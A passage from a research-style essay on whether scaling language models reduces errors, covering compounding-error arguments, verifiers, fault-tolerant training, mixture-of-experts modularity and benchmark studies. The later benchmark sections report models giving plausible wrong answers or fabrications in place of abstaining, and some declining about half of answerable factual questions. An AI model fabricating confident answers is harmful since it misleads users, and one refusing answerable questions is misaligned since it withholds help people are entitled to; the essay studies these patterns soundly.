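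Yann LeCun made this the best-known theoretical argument against language models. He applies it to tokens, where e is the chance that the next token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. In slides from September 2025, he gives the formula "assuming independence of errors" and calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the argument to a paper LeCun wrote in 2022. Miranda calculates that the chance of success halves after about 70 tokens if e is 1 percent, and after about 700 if e is 0.1 percent.

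Language models write coherent pages that are far longer than this, so either e is extremely small or the formula doesn't describe them.

The formula also helps explain Ord's paradox. On a task of 100 steps, lowering e from 2 percent to 1 percent raises the success rate from 13 percent to 37 percent, and lowering it to 0.5 percent raises it to 61 percent. The longest task that a model completes half the time has about 0.69/e steps, so it doubles whenever e halves. Modest improvements per step therefore produce large gains on whole tasks, but they may still require much more compute. If e fell in proportion to the reducible loss, which nobody has established, tasks ten times longer would take 400,000 times the compute.

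### Errors that are neither independent nor final

In a 2024 interview, LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). The formula also makes the strong assumption that no later step can repair an error.

*Faith and Fate* (2023) gives a more formal version of the argument that allows for some recovery. For a task that combines n independent uses of one operation, the chance of failure is greater than

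(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − e)ⁿ)

where c is the chance that wrong parts happen to combine into a right answer. As n grows, this approaches 1 − c. If luck rescues a tenth of the bad cases, long tasks fail at least 90 percent of the time. The paper has a similar result for an operation that takes its own output as input. In both cases the recovery is accidental, so neither result covers a system that looks for its mistakes.

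Models do sometimes find their own errors. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* presents the most direct reply to the claim that errors only accumulate, a reply Arbuzov and colleagues credit to the writer Gwern. A model that reasons in text can write a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. This disproves the claim, but it doesn't establish how often models correct themselves.

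Success on long tasks depends heavily on how often a system recovers from its errors. Miranda proposes a model in which each step takes an on-track answer off track with probability e and brings an off-track answer back with probability r. Over a long run, the answer is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time, whatever the length. If e is 1 percent and r is 20 percent, the answer has a 95 percent chance of being on track after either 100 or 10,000 steps. If e stays the same but r is zero, the chance of success after 10,000 steps is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Miranda suggests fitting the curves with and without recovery to the success rates of real systems at different lengths, especially systems with a verifier such as a proof checker, but reports no results.

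Dependence between errors can also raise the error rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which earlier mistakes stay in the text and make later ones more likely. If the first step fails with probability q, step t fails with probability about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where c is the strength of the effect. With q at 0.1 percent and c at 1 percent, the failure rate is 0.27 percent at step 100 and about 2 percent at step 300. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't fit the numbers to any language model.

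There is some evidence of such an effect in arithmetic. The last digit of a product is easy to find, since it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models often got this digit wrong when they wrote out the whole product, and did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. One explanation in the paper is that text containing errors is likely to continue with more errors, so a wrong digit makes later mistakes more likely. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) proposes that every reasoning step is less likely to be correct than the one before. It infers this from a measured decline in the information that steps carry, and presents the exact form as a hypothesis.

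Arbuzov and colleagues think the formula goes wrong by treating all tokens alike. They divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, where a mistake changes the meaning, and n − k others that the surrounding text largely determines:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If e_non, the error rate on non-key tokens, is close to zero, reliability depends on k, the number of key tokens. Suppose a 10,000-token text has 100 key tokens and the model gets each of them wrong 1 percent of the time. The whole text is then correct 37 percent of the time. If k levels off as texts get longer, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions, reliability stops falling.

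The error rate therefore depends on how k grows, and there is little evidence about that. About 9 percent of tokens were measured to be key tokens. If that share is constant, the same text has 900 key tokens and is correct about 0.01 percent of the time, so accuracy still declines exponentially, but more slowly than LeCun's formula implies. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k grows more slowly than n, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

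There is evidence that errors on key tokens vary from one attempt to the next. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised one model's accuracy on grade-school math problems by 17.9 percentage points without retraining. Voting doesn't help when the model lacks a necessary fact, because the attempts then share the same error.

### Ceilings that scaling can't raise

Some failures have nothing to do with compounding. If a user asks for a report "in the usual format" and doesn't say what that is, a perfect model could still get it wrong. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for such cases:

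R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

X is the prompt and Y is the desired output. H(Y), the entropy, measures in bits how uncertain the output is without the prompt. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is how many of those bits the prompt removes. If 16 outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is 4 bits. A prompt that narrows them to two equally likely outputs leaves 1 bit, so it removes 3 of the 4 bits and R* is 0.75.

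No model can exceed this ceiling, whatever its size or design. The proof uses the standard information-theory theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source. R* isn't a success rate, though. In the example, the best possible model would pick the right output only half the time.

Majumdar splits the shortfall, 1 − R*, into two gaps. The resolvable gap comes from information that exists and that someone could supply, such as the company's template. The unresolvable gap comes from matters with no settled answer, such as taste. This gives three classes of task:

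| Class | Gaps | Examples | What scaling leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | None | Formal proofs, arithmetic, fully specified code | Nothing in principle |
| Ideally verifiable | Resolvable only | Factual questions, medical diagnosis, vaguely specified code | Someone must supply the missing information |
| Unverifiable | Some unresolvable | Creative writing, open-ended advice | Part of the gap stays open whatever anyone supplies |

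In the same analysis, E, the floor in the Chinchilla formula, is the uncertainty that remains after the prompt, averaged over the training mixture. More parameters and data do not reduce it, but a document search or a clarifying question can reduce the resolvable part for a given task. For an ideally verifiable task, the ceiling therefore applies only to scaling, and a developer can get past it with the right tools.

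As evidence, Majumdar compares the best scores on public benchmarks. On mathematics benchmarks where progress has levelled off, the top scores are nearly perfect, while most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but disagreement among judges might produce the same pattern. Counting the openness of creative writing as unreliability is also odd, because a reader may be happy with many different poems written from the same prompt.

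Majumdar adds a compounding result. If every step has at least a probability ε of going wrong beyond what the task tolerates, then the chance of an acceptable output of length L is at most

γ(L) × exp(−εL)

The exponential is essentially LeCun's formula. The factor γ(L) is at most 1 and shrinks as earlier errors make later ones more likely. The proof assumes that later tokens never bring a wrong text closer to the right one. LeCun's critics dispute that errors are irreversible in this way.

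How fast γ(L) shrinks should depend on how strongly distant parts of the output depend on each other. Majumdar argues that code is robust because most of its constraints are local, like matching brackets, whereas an early mistake in a poem can spoil all of it. The theorem is weaker than this argument. It shows that γ(L) shrinks no faster than exponentially for code and at least that fast for poetry. But Majumdar also notes that γ(L) can't shrink faster than exponentially for any task, so the bound for code is informative only if its exponential rate is small.

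### Perfect and imperfect verifiers

Intermittent checking limits the accumulated error. In Majumdar's proposition, a verifier occasionally inspects the text so far and replaces it with a correct version if it finds a deviation. An early mistake then raises the error rate only until the next inspection. The proposition concerns only γ(L), the accumulated part of the error, so it doesn't imply that checked output of any length will be reliable.

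The verifier in this result is an oracle that can detect a deviation while the text is still unfinished, supplies the correct text, and never introduces an error into text that was right. Software tests do much less, because a failed test shows that something is wrong but not how to fix it. Majumdar accepts that such an oracle is roughly available for code but not for poetry, where a line's quality depends on lines not yet written. The proposition also assumes that checking uses no resources.

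A calculation for a task of 1,000 steps, with a 1 percent error rate per step, shows how much it matters that the verifier is perfect. The verifier checks the work after every ten steps and, if it finds an error, sends those ten steps back to be redone. The calculation assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work and that each new attempt is independent of the last.

| Share of faulty ten-step blocks the verifier misses | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
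|---|---|
| No verifier | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 0% | 100% |

With an imperfect verifier, success still falls exponentially with length, but the rate depends on the errors the verifier misses. A verifier that misses a tenth of the faulty blocks cuts the effective error rate about tenfold, and the repeated attempts add only about 10 percent to the compute needed to generate the work. Achieving the same cut through size alone might take 400,000 times the compute. Correction therefore uses far less compute, even if checking the work takes several times as much as generating it.

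Checking answers and retrying the ones that fail is the best reply to the claim that small scaling exponents make reliability too expensive. It requires a verifier that catches most errors and new attempts that don't repeat the old mistake. Where both are missing, error rates still fall only slowly with scale.

### When the compute is enough

Whether any of this is sustainable depends on what developers are trying to achieve. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, state the condition for systems that look for new knowledge, such as proofs or molecules. In such a system a model generates candidates, a verifier filters them, and the accepted ones go into the training of the next model. The search is sustainable as long as the compute it requires stays below the compute available:

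C(t) ≳ c × D(t)^α

C(t) is the total compute available by time t, D(t) is the number of distinct discoveries the developer wants by then, and c is the compute needed to generate one candidate, roughly 2 × parameters × tokens. The symbol ≳ means the inequality holds up to a constant factor. The exponent α is greater than 1 because the model keeps repeating easy discoveries. With α at 1.5, ten times as many discoveries take about 32 times the compute.

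If compute grows exponentially, discoveries can too, but more slowly. With fivefold growth in compute a year and an α of 1.5, discoveries could almost triple each year. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest values of α from about 2 for elementary mathematics down to 1.05 for open problems, but these are unmeasured placeholders. The condition also leaves out the resources needed for verification, and including them would make it stricter.

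The same test works for training models, though NOVA doesn't apply it there. With fivefold growth in compute each year, a developer can cut the reducible loss by a quarter each year. Halving it each year requires each year's compute to be about 49 times the last, so a developer who tries will soon fail. Whether a small exponent makes scaling unsustainable therefore depends on how fast the loss has to fall.

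NOVA also makes the rare argument that correction has to improve as a system advances. As a search uses up the easy discoveries, new ones become rarer among the candidates, but the verifier keeps accepting a share of the invalid candidates. Suppose half the candidates are invalid, and the verifier wrongly accepts 1 percent of those and accepts every valid one. If 1 percent of candidates are real discoveries, the system collects one false result for every two real discoveries. If only 0.1 percent are, it collects five false results for every real discovery. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. The false results then go into the next round of training.

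Avoiding the trap requires the verifier's false acceptance rate to fall in proportion to the frequency of new discoveries. This requirement is close to premise 3, but it depends on the difficulty of the remaining problems instead of the size of the model. Formal mathematics avoids the trap because proof checkers accept almost no false proofs. Searches for new molecules don't, because they rely on experiments and simulations that sometimes give the wrong answer.

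## Training experiments with hardware faults and with modular networks

Researchers can test directly whether error correction and modularity develop on their own as networks grow or require deliberate effort. They train networks of several sizes, change only the amount of noise or the degree of modularity, and compare the results. The largest such experiment on error correction involves faulty chips. The modularity experiments range from toy problems with a known structure to mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

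### Language models trained on faulty arithmetic

For *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt and colleagues used 40,000 GPU-hours to train thousands of small language models on web text. The models used the design of Meta's open model Llama 2 and came in sixteen sizes, from 8 million to 930 million parameters. Whenever a model ran, the researchers divided the numbers entering its matrix multiplications into blocks of four and set each block to zero with probability p. This imitates a chip that detects a faulty sum and discards the last four products. They tried seventeen values of p, from 0 to 20 percent.

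These multiplications make up more than 99 percent of the arithmetic in a large model. Everything else, such as the lookup that turns tokens into numbers, ran without faults. Each sequence of text had a new random set of faults, so a model couldn't learn to avoid particular broken components. It had to store and process information in a way that still worked after losing almost any small set of numbers.

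The researchers measured the effect of the faults by how large a fault-free model would have to be to reach the same loss. For example, if a model with 100 million parameters, running with faults, predicts text as well as a fault-free model with 60 million, its useful capacity is 60 percent. The other 40 percent is in effect spent compensating for errors.

The usual scaling law doesn't fit these models. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss from limited size is A/Nᵃ, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. With faults the line bends, and the researchers replaced that term with

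size loss = exp(a₀ − a₁n − a₂n²), where n = ln(N / 40 million)

When a₂ is zero, this reduces to the Chinchilla term with a₁ as its exponent. Faults lower a₁ and raise a₂ above zero. At around 40 million parameters, a model with faults therefore gains less from growth than a fault-free model, and its useful capacity falls. But a₂ makes the line steeper as the model grows. Once its slope matches that of the fault-free model, useful capacity recovers with further growth. McCourt and colleagues take this recovery as their evidence for "good" codes.

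The bend also appears in the measurements once the researchers subtract the estimated effect of limited data. This correction matters most for the largest models. The researchers trained the ten smaller sizes on up to 320 tokens per parameter, but the six larger ones on no more than 20, because longer runs would have cost too much. The capacity curves assume unlimited training data, so for the larger sizes they rely on an estimate of what further training would have achieved.

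Faults also make training data less effective, which the curves for useful capacity don't include. The exponent b in the data term B/Dᵇ shrinks as p rises, so a model with faults needs several tokens to learn what a fault-free model learns from one, and this multiple increases with the amount of text. For example, if faults cut b by 10 percent, ten times as much text would raise the multiple by about 26 percent. So the data overhead keeps growing even if the parameter overhead levels off, at least over the range where the formula holds.

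### When training leaves the faults out

Models trained without faults did much worse. McCourt and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model this way on eight amounts of text, the largest about a hundred times the smallest, and then ran the trained models on simulated faulty hardware. More training helped less than usual at low fault rates and could make the predictions worse at higher rates.

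Part of the damage was that the models spread their predictions too evenly over the possible next tokens, which a developer could undo by rescaling the output. The rest scrambled the predictions in a way that no rescaling could repair. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

A possible explanation is that ordinary models depend on a few "super weights", single parameters with such a large effect that a fault in one can turn the output into nonsense. Earlier research found that such outsized features become more common the longer a model trains. McCourt and colleagues think this may be why extra training made their models more fragile, but they didn't test it.

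This result is mixed evidence for premise 2. More data didn't protect ordinary models against faults, so someone had to add faults to the training. But once faults increased the loss, training produced protection without a designed error-correcting code, as evolution did in the group's earlier simulations of small networks.

### How far the result extends

McCourt and colleagues conjecture that, below some threshold fault rate, useful capacity stays above a fixed fraction however large the model becomes. Their formula can't confirm or refute this, because if it held at every model size, useful capacity would exceed 100 percent in large enough models. The actual behavior at those sizes depends on the loss floor, E.

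If faults raise E, the floor on the loss, even slightly, the conjecture fails. No model with faults, whatever its size, could then get below the higher floor, but a large enough fault-free model could. Past that point, extra parameters would be wasted and useful capacity would fall towards zero. The experiments couldn't detect a change in E because even in the largest models the loss from limited size was about half of E. The researchers therefore assumed the same E at every fault rate.

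They estimate that a proper test, with models of about 100 billion parameters, would take 10²⁶ operations and 100 million GPU-hours, or 2,500 times as much as their own experiment. A first step that would take less compute is to train small models on simpler data, where these models can get close to the floor.

The results of such a test will apply only to hardware. At best, this kind of training gets the model to make the prediction it would have made on a perfect chip, and that prediction may be false.

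### Why modules could need less data

In theory, a modular network with the right parts could learn from far fewer examples. Suppose it takes ten examples to learn how an output depends on one number. If the output depends on six numbers that can interact in any way, covering all the combinations takes a million (10⁶) examples. If the output is the sum of six separate effects, one for each number, about sixty examples might be enough, provided the learner can separate the effects.

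Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) turn this intuition into a theorem in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. They treat a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, a common simplification that lets them calculate the expected error exactly. A monolithic network, one with no separate modules, has to learn a function of all m input dimensions at once. Such a function has roughly Ω²ᵐ free parameters, where Ω is a constant. A value of 1.57 fits their experiments best, so each extra dimension multiplies the number of free parameters by about 2.5. The number of training examples needed also grows exponentially with m.

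Their modular network has the form

f(x) = f₁(U₁x) + f₂(U₂x) + … + f_K(U_Kx)

Each U projects the m-dimensional input onto a small number of dimensions, b, and each module f receives only its own projection. If the task has this form, the difficulty of learning each module depends on b, and learning no longer gets exponentially harder as m grows.

Boopathy and colleagues describe the amount of data needed as independent of m, which slightly overstates their result. Their proof assumes that the network has more than m × b parameters, and m drops out of the error only when the training set contains more output values than there are parameters. The data must therefore still grow roughly in proportion to m. But linear growth is much slower than exponential growth, and with many dimensions the difference could make an otherwise impossible task practical.

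### Finding the right modules

A modular design doesn't guarantee that training will find the right modules. Boopathy and colleagues therefore look for good projections before normal training begins:

1. Start with a random projection and a batch of training examples.
2. Measure how similar each pair of examples looks after the projection.
3. Calculate how large the parameters would have to be to fit the correct outputs exactly. They have to be large if two examples look alike after the projection but have very different outputs.
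4. Adjust the projection to reduce that size, and repeat with new batches.
5. Do the same from a different random start for every module, then train the whole network as usual.

In the first test, the correct output was a sum of wave-shaped functions, each depending on one direction in an input of two to nine dimensions. A modular network using the new method needed fewer examples than a monolithic network to reach the same error, and its projections lined up with the true directions. Without the new method, a modular network needed more examples than the monolithic one.

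The second test joined several small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset into one long input and required the network to classify each one. With six photographs in combinations of classes that never occurred in training, a monolithic network classified 42.6 percent of the photographs correctly, an ordinary modular network 45.3 percent, and the new method 49.9 percent. Random guessing would get 10 percent right. When the researchers added heavy noise to the training images, the new method lost its advantage over the ordinary modular network.

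The gains are real, but the problems suit the theory very well. The researchers knew that each task was a sum of separate parts, and they chose the similarity measure accordingly. For the photographs, they gave all the modules the same weights because every part of the task was the same. In practice, the amount of data needed still rose with the number of dimensions, which they attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

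The modular-network experiments didn't include language models, and nobody knows whether predicting text splits into parts that each depend on a few dimensions of the input. The closest large-scale equivalent is a mixture of experts, but it doesn't meet the theorem's main condition because its router passes each chosen expert the token's whole internal representation instead of a small projection of it. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law, not the exponents. Under those conditions, experts reduce the resources every model needs by a similar factor, but each further improvement still takes the same proportional increase in resources.

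### What sparse experts save

A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, can need much more compute than a mixture of experts to reach the same loss. Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group measured this difference in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) by training over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of sparsity, they kept the compute per token fixed and added experts, so the share active for each token fell from 100 percent to 0.8 percent. The lowest share gave the lowest loss at every compute budget they tried.

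Their fitted formula gives the following savings for a training budget of 10²² operations, with experts of about the best size:

| Share of experts active for each token | Compute a dense model needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 100% (dense) | 1 times as much |
| 10% | 4 times |
| 3.1% | 7 times |
| 0.8% | 11 times |
| Approaching 0% | 14 times |

The last row is an extrapolation, but it shows how the savings taper off. Going from 10 percent to 3.1 percent takes about three times as many experts and nearly doubles the saving, but going all the way from there to practically zero only doubles it again.

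The formula also implies that, with 3.1 percent of experts active, the saving grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in budget, which would be a small improvement in the exponent as well as the constant. But most of the evidence comes from budgets of at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations, far below those of the largest training runs.

Tian and colleagues checked the prediction at 3.1 percent by training a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token. Its final loss was within 0.01 of that of a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which used over seven times as much compute on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model scored slightly higher on average across benchmarks, 45.5 against 44.0, but lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 35.7 against 48.0.

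### Where the savings stop

That gap may not be due to chance. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, all on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts always lowered the training loss, and it also improved answers to trivia and common-sense questions. On grade-school mathematics, adding experts helped up to a point and then made performance worse. Neither extra training with reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answering time removed this pattern.

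Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token were better at reasoning. Reasoning also peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting idle parameters, which means about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Since all the models were trained on the same amount of text, each added expert left less text per parameter. A developer with more data could probably add more experts before reasoning suffered. The limit in these experiments, which scaling laws fitted only to the loss would miss, is therefore partly due to a shortage of data.

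Computer clusters impose a different limit. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, Amazon, 2026) fitted a scaling law to sparse models with up to 79 billion parameters. For a fixed number of operations, the predicted loss kept falling as the share of idle parameters rose to 98.5 percent, the highest level tested. Tian and colleagues also found no best level of sparsity, and report that their result agrees with an earlier study, *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025).

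But developers pay for GPU time, not for operations. Idle parameters still take up memory, so the experts have to be spread over many chips, and tokens have to travel between them. Each expert also processes a smaller batch, which uses the chip less efficiently. In one comparison on 512 GPUs, Sarkar and colleagues estimated that the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one.

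When they took these delays into account, the researchers found a best level of sparsity. For 256 GPUs running for 20 days, the best model had 96 experts per layer and used two for each token, leaving 95.6 percent of its parameters idle. It would run at only about 12 percent of the GPUs' peak speed. The researchers then trained real models with up to 250 billion parameters and confirmed that the ranking of designs reversed when they counted hardware time instead of operations. Faster connections or more memory in the cluster would change the best level of sparsity.

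### Whether an expert can fail alone

These savings don't require experts to be modules in the ordinary sense. Salatiello points out that when modules can work without constant coordination, a local failure stays local. An engineer can also leave out a module the system doesn't need. Most mixtures of experts do badly when experts are removed. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard model with 128 experts per layer, then kept only the experts most relevant to one subject, such as physics. With a quarter of the experts left, scores on questions about that subject fell by about 10 percentage points, and with an eighth left they fell by about 15.

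One reason is that the model selects experts separately for each token, so a single document uses most of them. In standard models, experts tend to specialise in features such as prepositions or punctuation, which appear in text on every subject.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found more specialisation by examining individual neurons within the experts. For each of six models, they selected the 6.25 percent of neurons that contributed most to text from a given field, such as medicine or code. Two samples of text from the same field shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples from different fields.

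Some experts hold far more than their share of the neurons that matter to only one field, and the router sends them more of that field's text. But these experts also contain neurons that serve other fields, so removing one expert would damage several skills and still leave parts of the targeted skill elsewhere in the network.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), however, simulated hardware failures in DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, and found that it could lose up to one in 32 of its experts with minimal effect on accuracy, even when those were the experts it used most often. This looks more like redundancy than independence, since the remaining experts evidently make up for the missing ones.

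Some experts are much harder to do without. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identified experts whose removal made DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, repeat itself and lose its ability to reason. Removing such experts from a smaller Qwen model had the same effect. The two findings are compatible if ReviveMoE's simulated failures missed these experts. That could have happened because ReviveMoE chose which experts to remove by how often the model used them or at regular intervals. These "super experts" resemble the super weights in ordinary models, and because the whole model depends on them, they are the opposite of modules that fail independently.

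The software that runs such models also makes GPUs depend on one another. According to *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026), dozens of GPUs process every token together, and in existing systems a fault in one forces a rebuild of the whole group. The paper proposes repairing only the affected part. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) instead keeps inactive spare copies of experts in the memory of other GPUs, ready to take over at once. Engineers can thus keep hardware failures local by using some extra memory, even though the experts themselves are entangled. A spare copy has the same parameters as the original, so it doesn't correct wrong answers.

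Independence is easier to achieve when each "expert" is a complete model. *Mixture of Thoughts* (2025) connected seven language models through a router and extra layers that let them exchange information. Removing one of the seven without retraining lowered accuracy by an average of 0.57 percentage points.

Developers can also train a single network to have more independent parts. Wang and colleagues' EMO model has the same design as their standard model, but is trained with an extra rule. For each document, the router first picks a pool of experts, for example 32 of the 128, and then picks each token's eight experts from that pool. Since a document usually keeps to one subject, experts that serve the same subject learn to work together, without anyone labelling the subjects.

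EMO lost about 1 percentage point with a quarter of its experts left and about 3 with an eighth left. The full model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard one on four of five groups of benchmarks and slightly above it on the fifth. This supports a modest version of premise 2, because a simple rule produced usable modules where standard training had not, in a model with 14 billion parameters and with only a small loss in performance. But the tests only involved removing experts, so they don't show that a developer could retrain one group without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, which is what Burges and colleagues wanted from a modular system.

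## Tests of whether larger models err less and correct themselves

Researchers can also compare models that have already been released, small with large or old with new. These tests cover much larger models than the training experiments did, but they isolate the effect of size less well, because developers who enlarge a model usually also change its data and training methods. Premise 2 is weakened if larger models either make far fewer errors or correct more of the errors they make.

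### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM series. They asked questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, wording each question fifteen ways, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

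Larger models with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none, but many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. People who checked the answers often accepted the wrong ones. The models did not become reliable at any level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and still failed some easy ones.

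Size was only part of the cause, because instruction training also cut avoidance sharply. Even among models without that training, though, the share of wrong answers rose with training compute. The early models' avoidance often consisted of unintelligible text rather than a cautious refusal to answer. Such text misleads fewer people than a plausible mistake does, but it doesn't show that the small models could detect which questions they would get wrong.

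Some newer models often decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half of the factual questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026), and GPT-oss-20B declined 56 percent. Declining this often makes a model less useful, but it shows that models don't have to stop declining as they improve. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, also in the benchmark, are nearly the same size and have equal knowledge, but Llama declined more often and gave false answers to 30 percent of the questions, compared with Gemma's 59 percent. A difference that large between models of nearly the same size must come from training or design.

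In comparisons within a model family, the larger model usually does better. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports how often models commit to an answer when they should abstain. The larger of two models did so less often in four families out of five. In the Qwen family, the rate fell from 38 percent at 4 billion parameters to 13 percent at 9 billion. The exception was Ministral, where the rate rose from 25 percent at 3 billion to 38 percent at 14 billion. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which gave 17 open models coding tasks that have no solution, likewise finds the highest risk in small and older models. The 2024 pattern therefore looks more like a result of how developers trained those models than a law of scale.

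### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two models with the same error rate can fail in different ways. One gives the same wrong answer every time, and the other gives a different answer on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

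If an agent's code passes a test in 70 percent of attempts, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average score is 0.7. That is 0.3 short of a perfect score, so the squared bias is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Together they equal the failure rate of 0.30, and variance makes up 70 percent of it. If the code passed only 10 percent of the time, variance would make up 10 percent of the error. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, therefore equals the pass rate on a single pass-or-fail test, so a model can become more incoherent by passing more often.

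The split between bias and variance matters for error correction because averaging repeated answers reduces only the variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini to difficult science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. At that rate, averaging 32 answers would remove about 97 percent of the variance.

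Their most consistent finding was that Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models were all more incoherent on questions that took them longer to reason through. Difficulty can't fully explain this, even though harder questions take longer. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning than the median were also more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

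The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. The researchers sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as models grew, so incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend is noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a curve, and increasing the transformers' size again reduced bias faster than variance.

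Larger models err less, and on hard tasks repetition may be able to fix a rising share of their remaining errors. An agent can't always repeat a task, though, because many actions are hard to undo. Inconsistency is also easy to miss. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on automating medical assessment, and several did excellently on one run but failed outright on another.

### How bad the errors are

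An error rate counts a wrong date and an invented court ruling equally. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, instead scored the answers of 21 open models from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabrication), and summarised them with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

N is the number of errors of severity m or worse, a is a constant, and b measures how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Ministral 14B both erred on 58.6 percent of the questions, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. Errors therefore become about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity in DeepSeek, and about 13 times rarer in Ministral.

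Larger dense models tended to have a lower b. The correlation between size and b was −0.56 when language models judged the answers and −0.86 when three people did. Wang concludes that larger models make fewer small errors, but that a higher share of their errors are severe fabrications.

This trend is fragile. Wang estimates b only from errors above a cutoff chosen separately for each model. With one low cutoff for every model, the correlation changes sign, to +0.79. The original correlation shrinks to −0.20 after adjustment for the models' overall error rates, and a value that small could easily be chance. Even if the trend is real, a larger model that makes far fewer errors may still fabricate less often in total. The tests also left out reasoning models and proprietary frontier models. The results are a good reason to report severity alongside accuracy, but only weak evidence that errors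 get worse as models grow.

### Long chains of simple steps

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the equivalence class problem, which requires only the rule that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. The researchers gave models a random list of equalities among up to 144 variables and asked whether two particular variables were equal. To answer, a model may have to apply the rule several times in a row. The researchers varied the number of equalities and recorded each model's highest error rate.

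| Model | Reasoning before answering | Highest error rate, 144 variables |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 | No | Over 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | About 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | Yes | About 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | About 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | About 1% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 is in the table twice, with reasoning off and on, so size can't explain the gap between its two results. With reasoning off, it got 4 percent of the questions wrong when the list stated the equality directly, 58 percent when it had to combine two equalities, and 85 percent when it had to combine three. The last figure is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing, though Zheng and colleagues call it near-random. The right answer is always "yes" when such a chain exists, so the model was probably defaulting to "no", a bias that voting wouldn't correct.

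Even with reasoning, R1 made more errors on longer chains. Its error rate was about 0.04 percent for chains of three equalities and 0.78 percent for chains of seven, roughly doubling with each added link. If the error rate per link were constant, the compounding formula would give only about 0.09 percent for seven. With 200 variables, R1's error rate rose above 10 percent for some lists.

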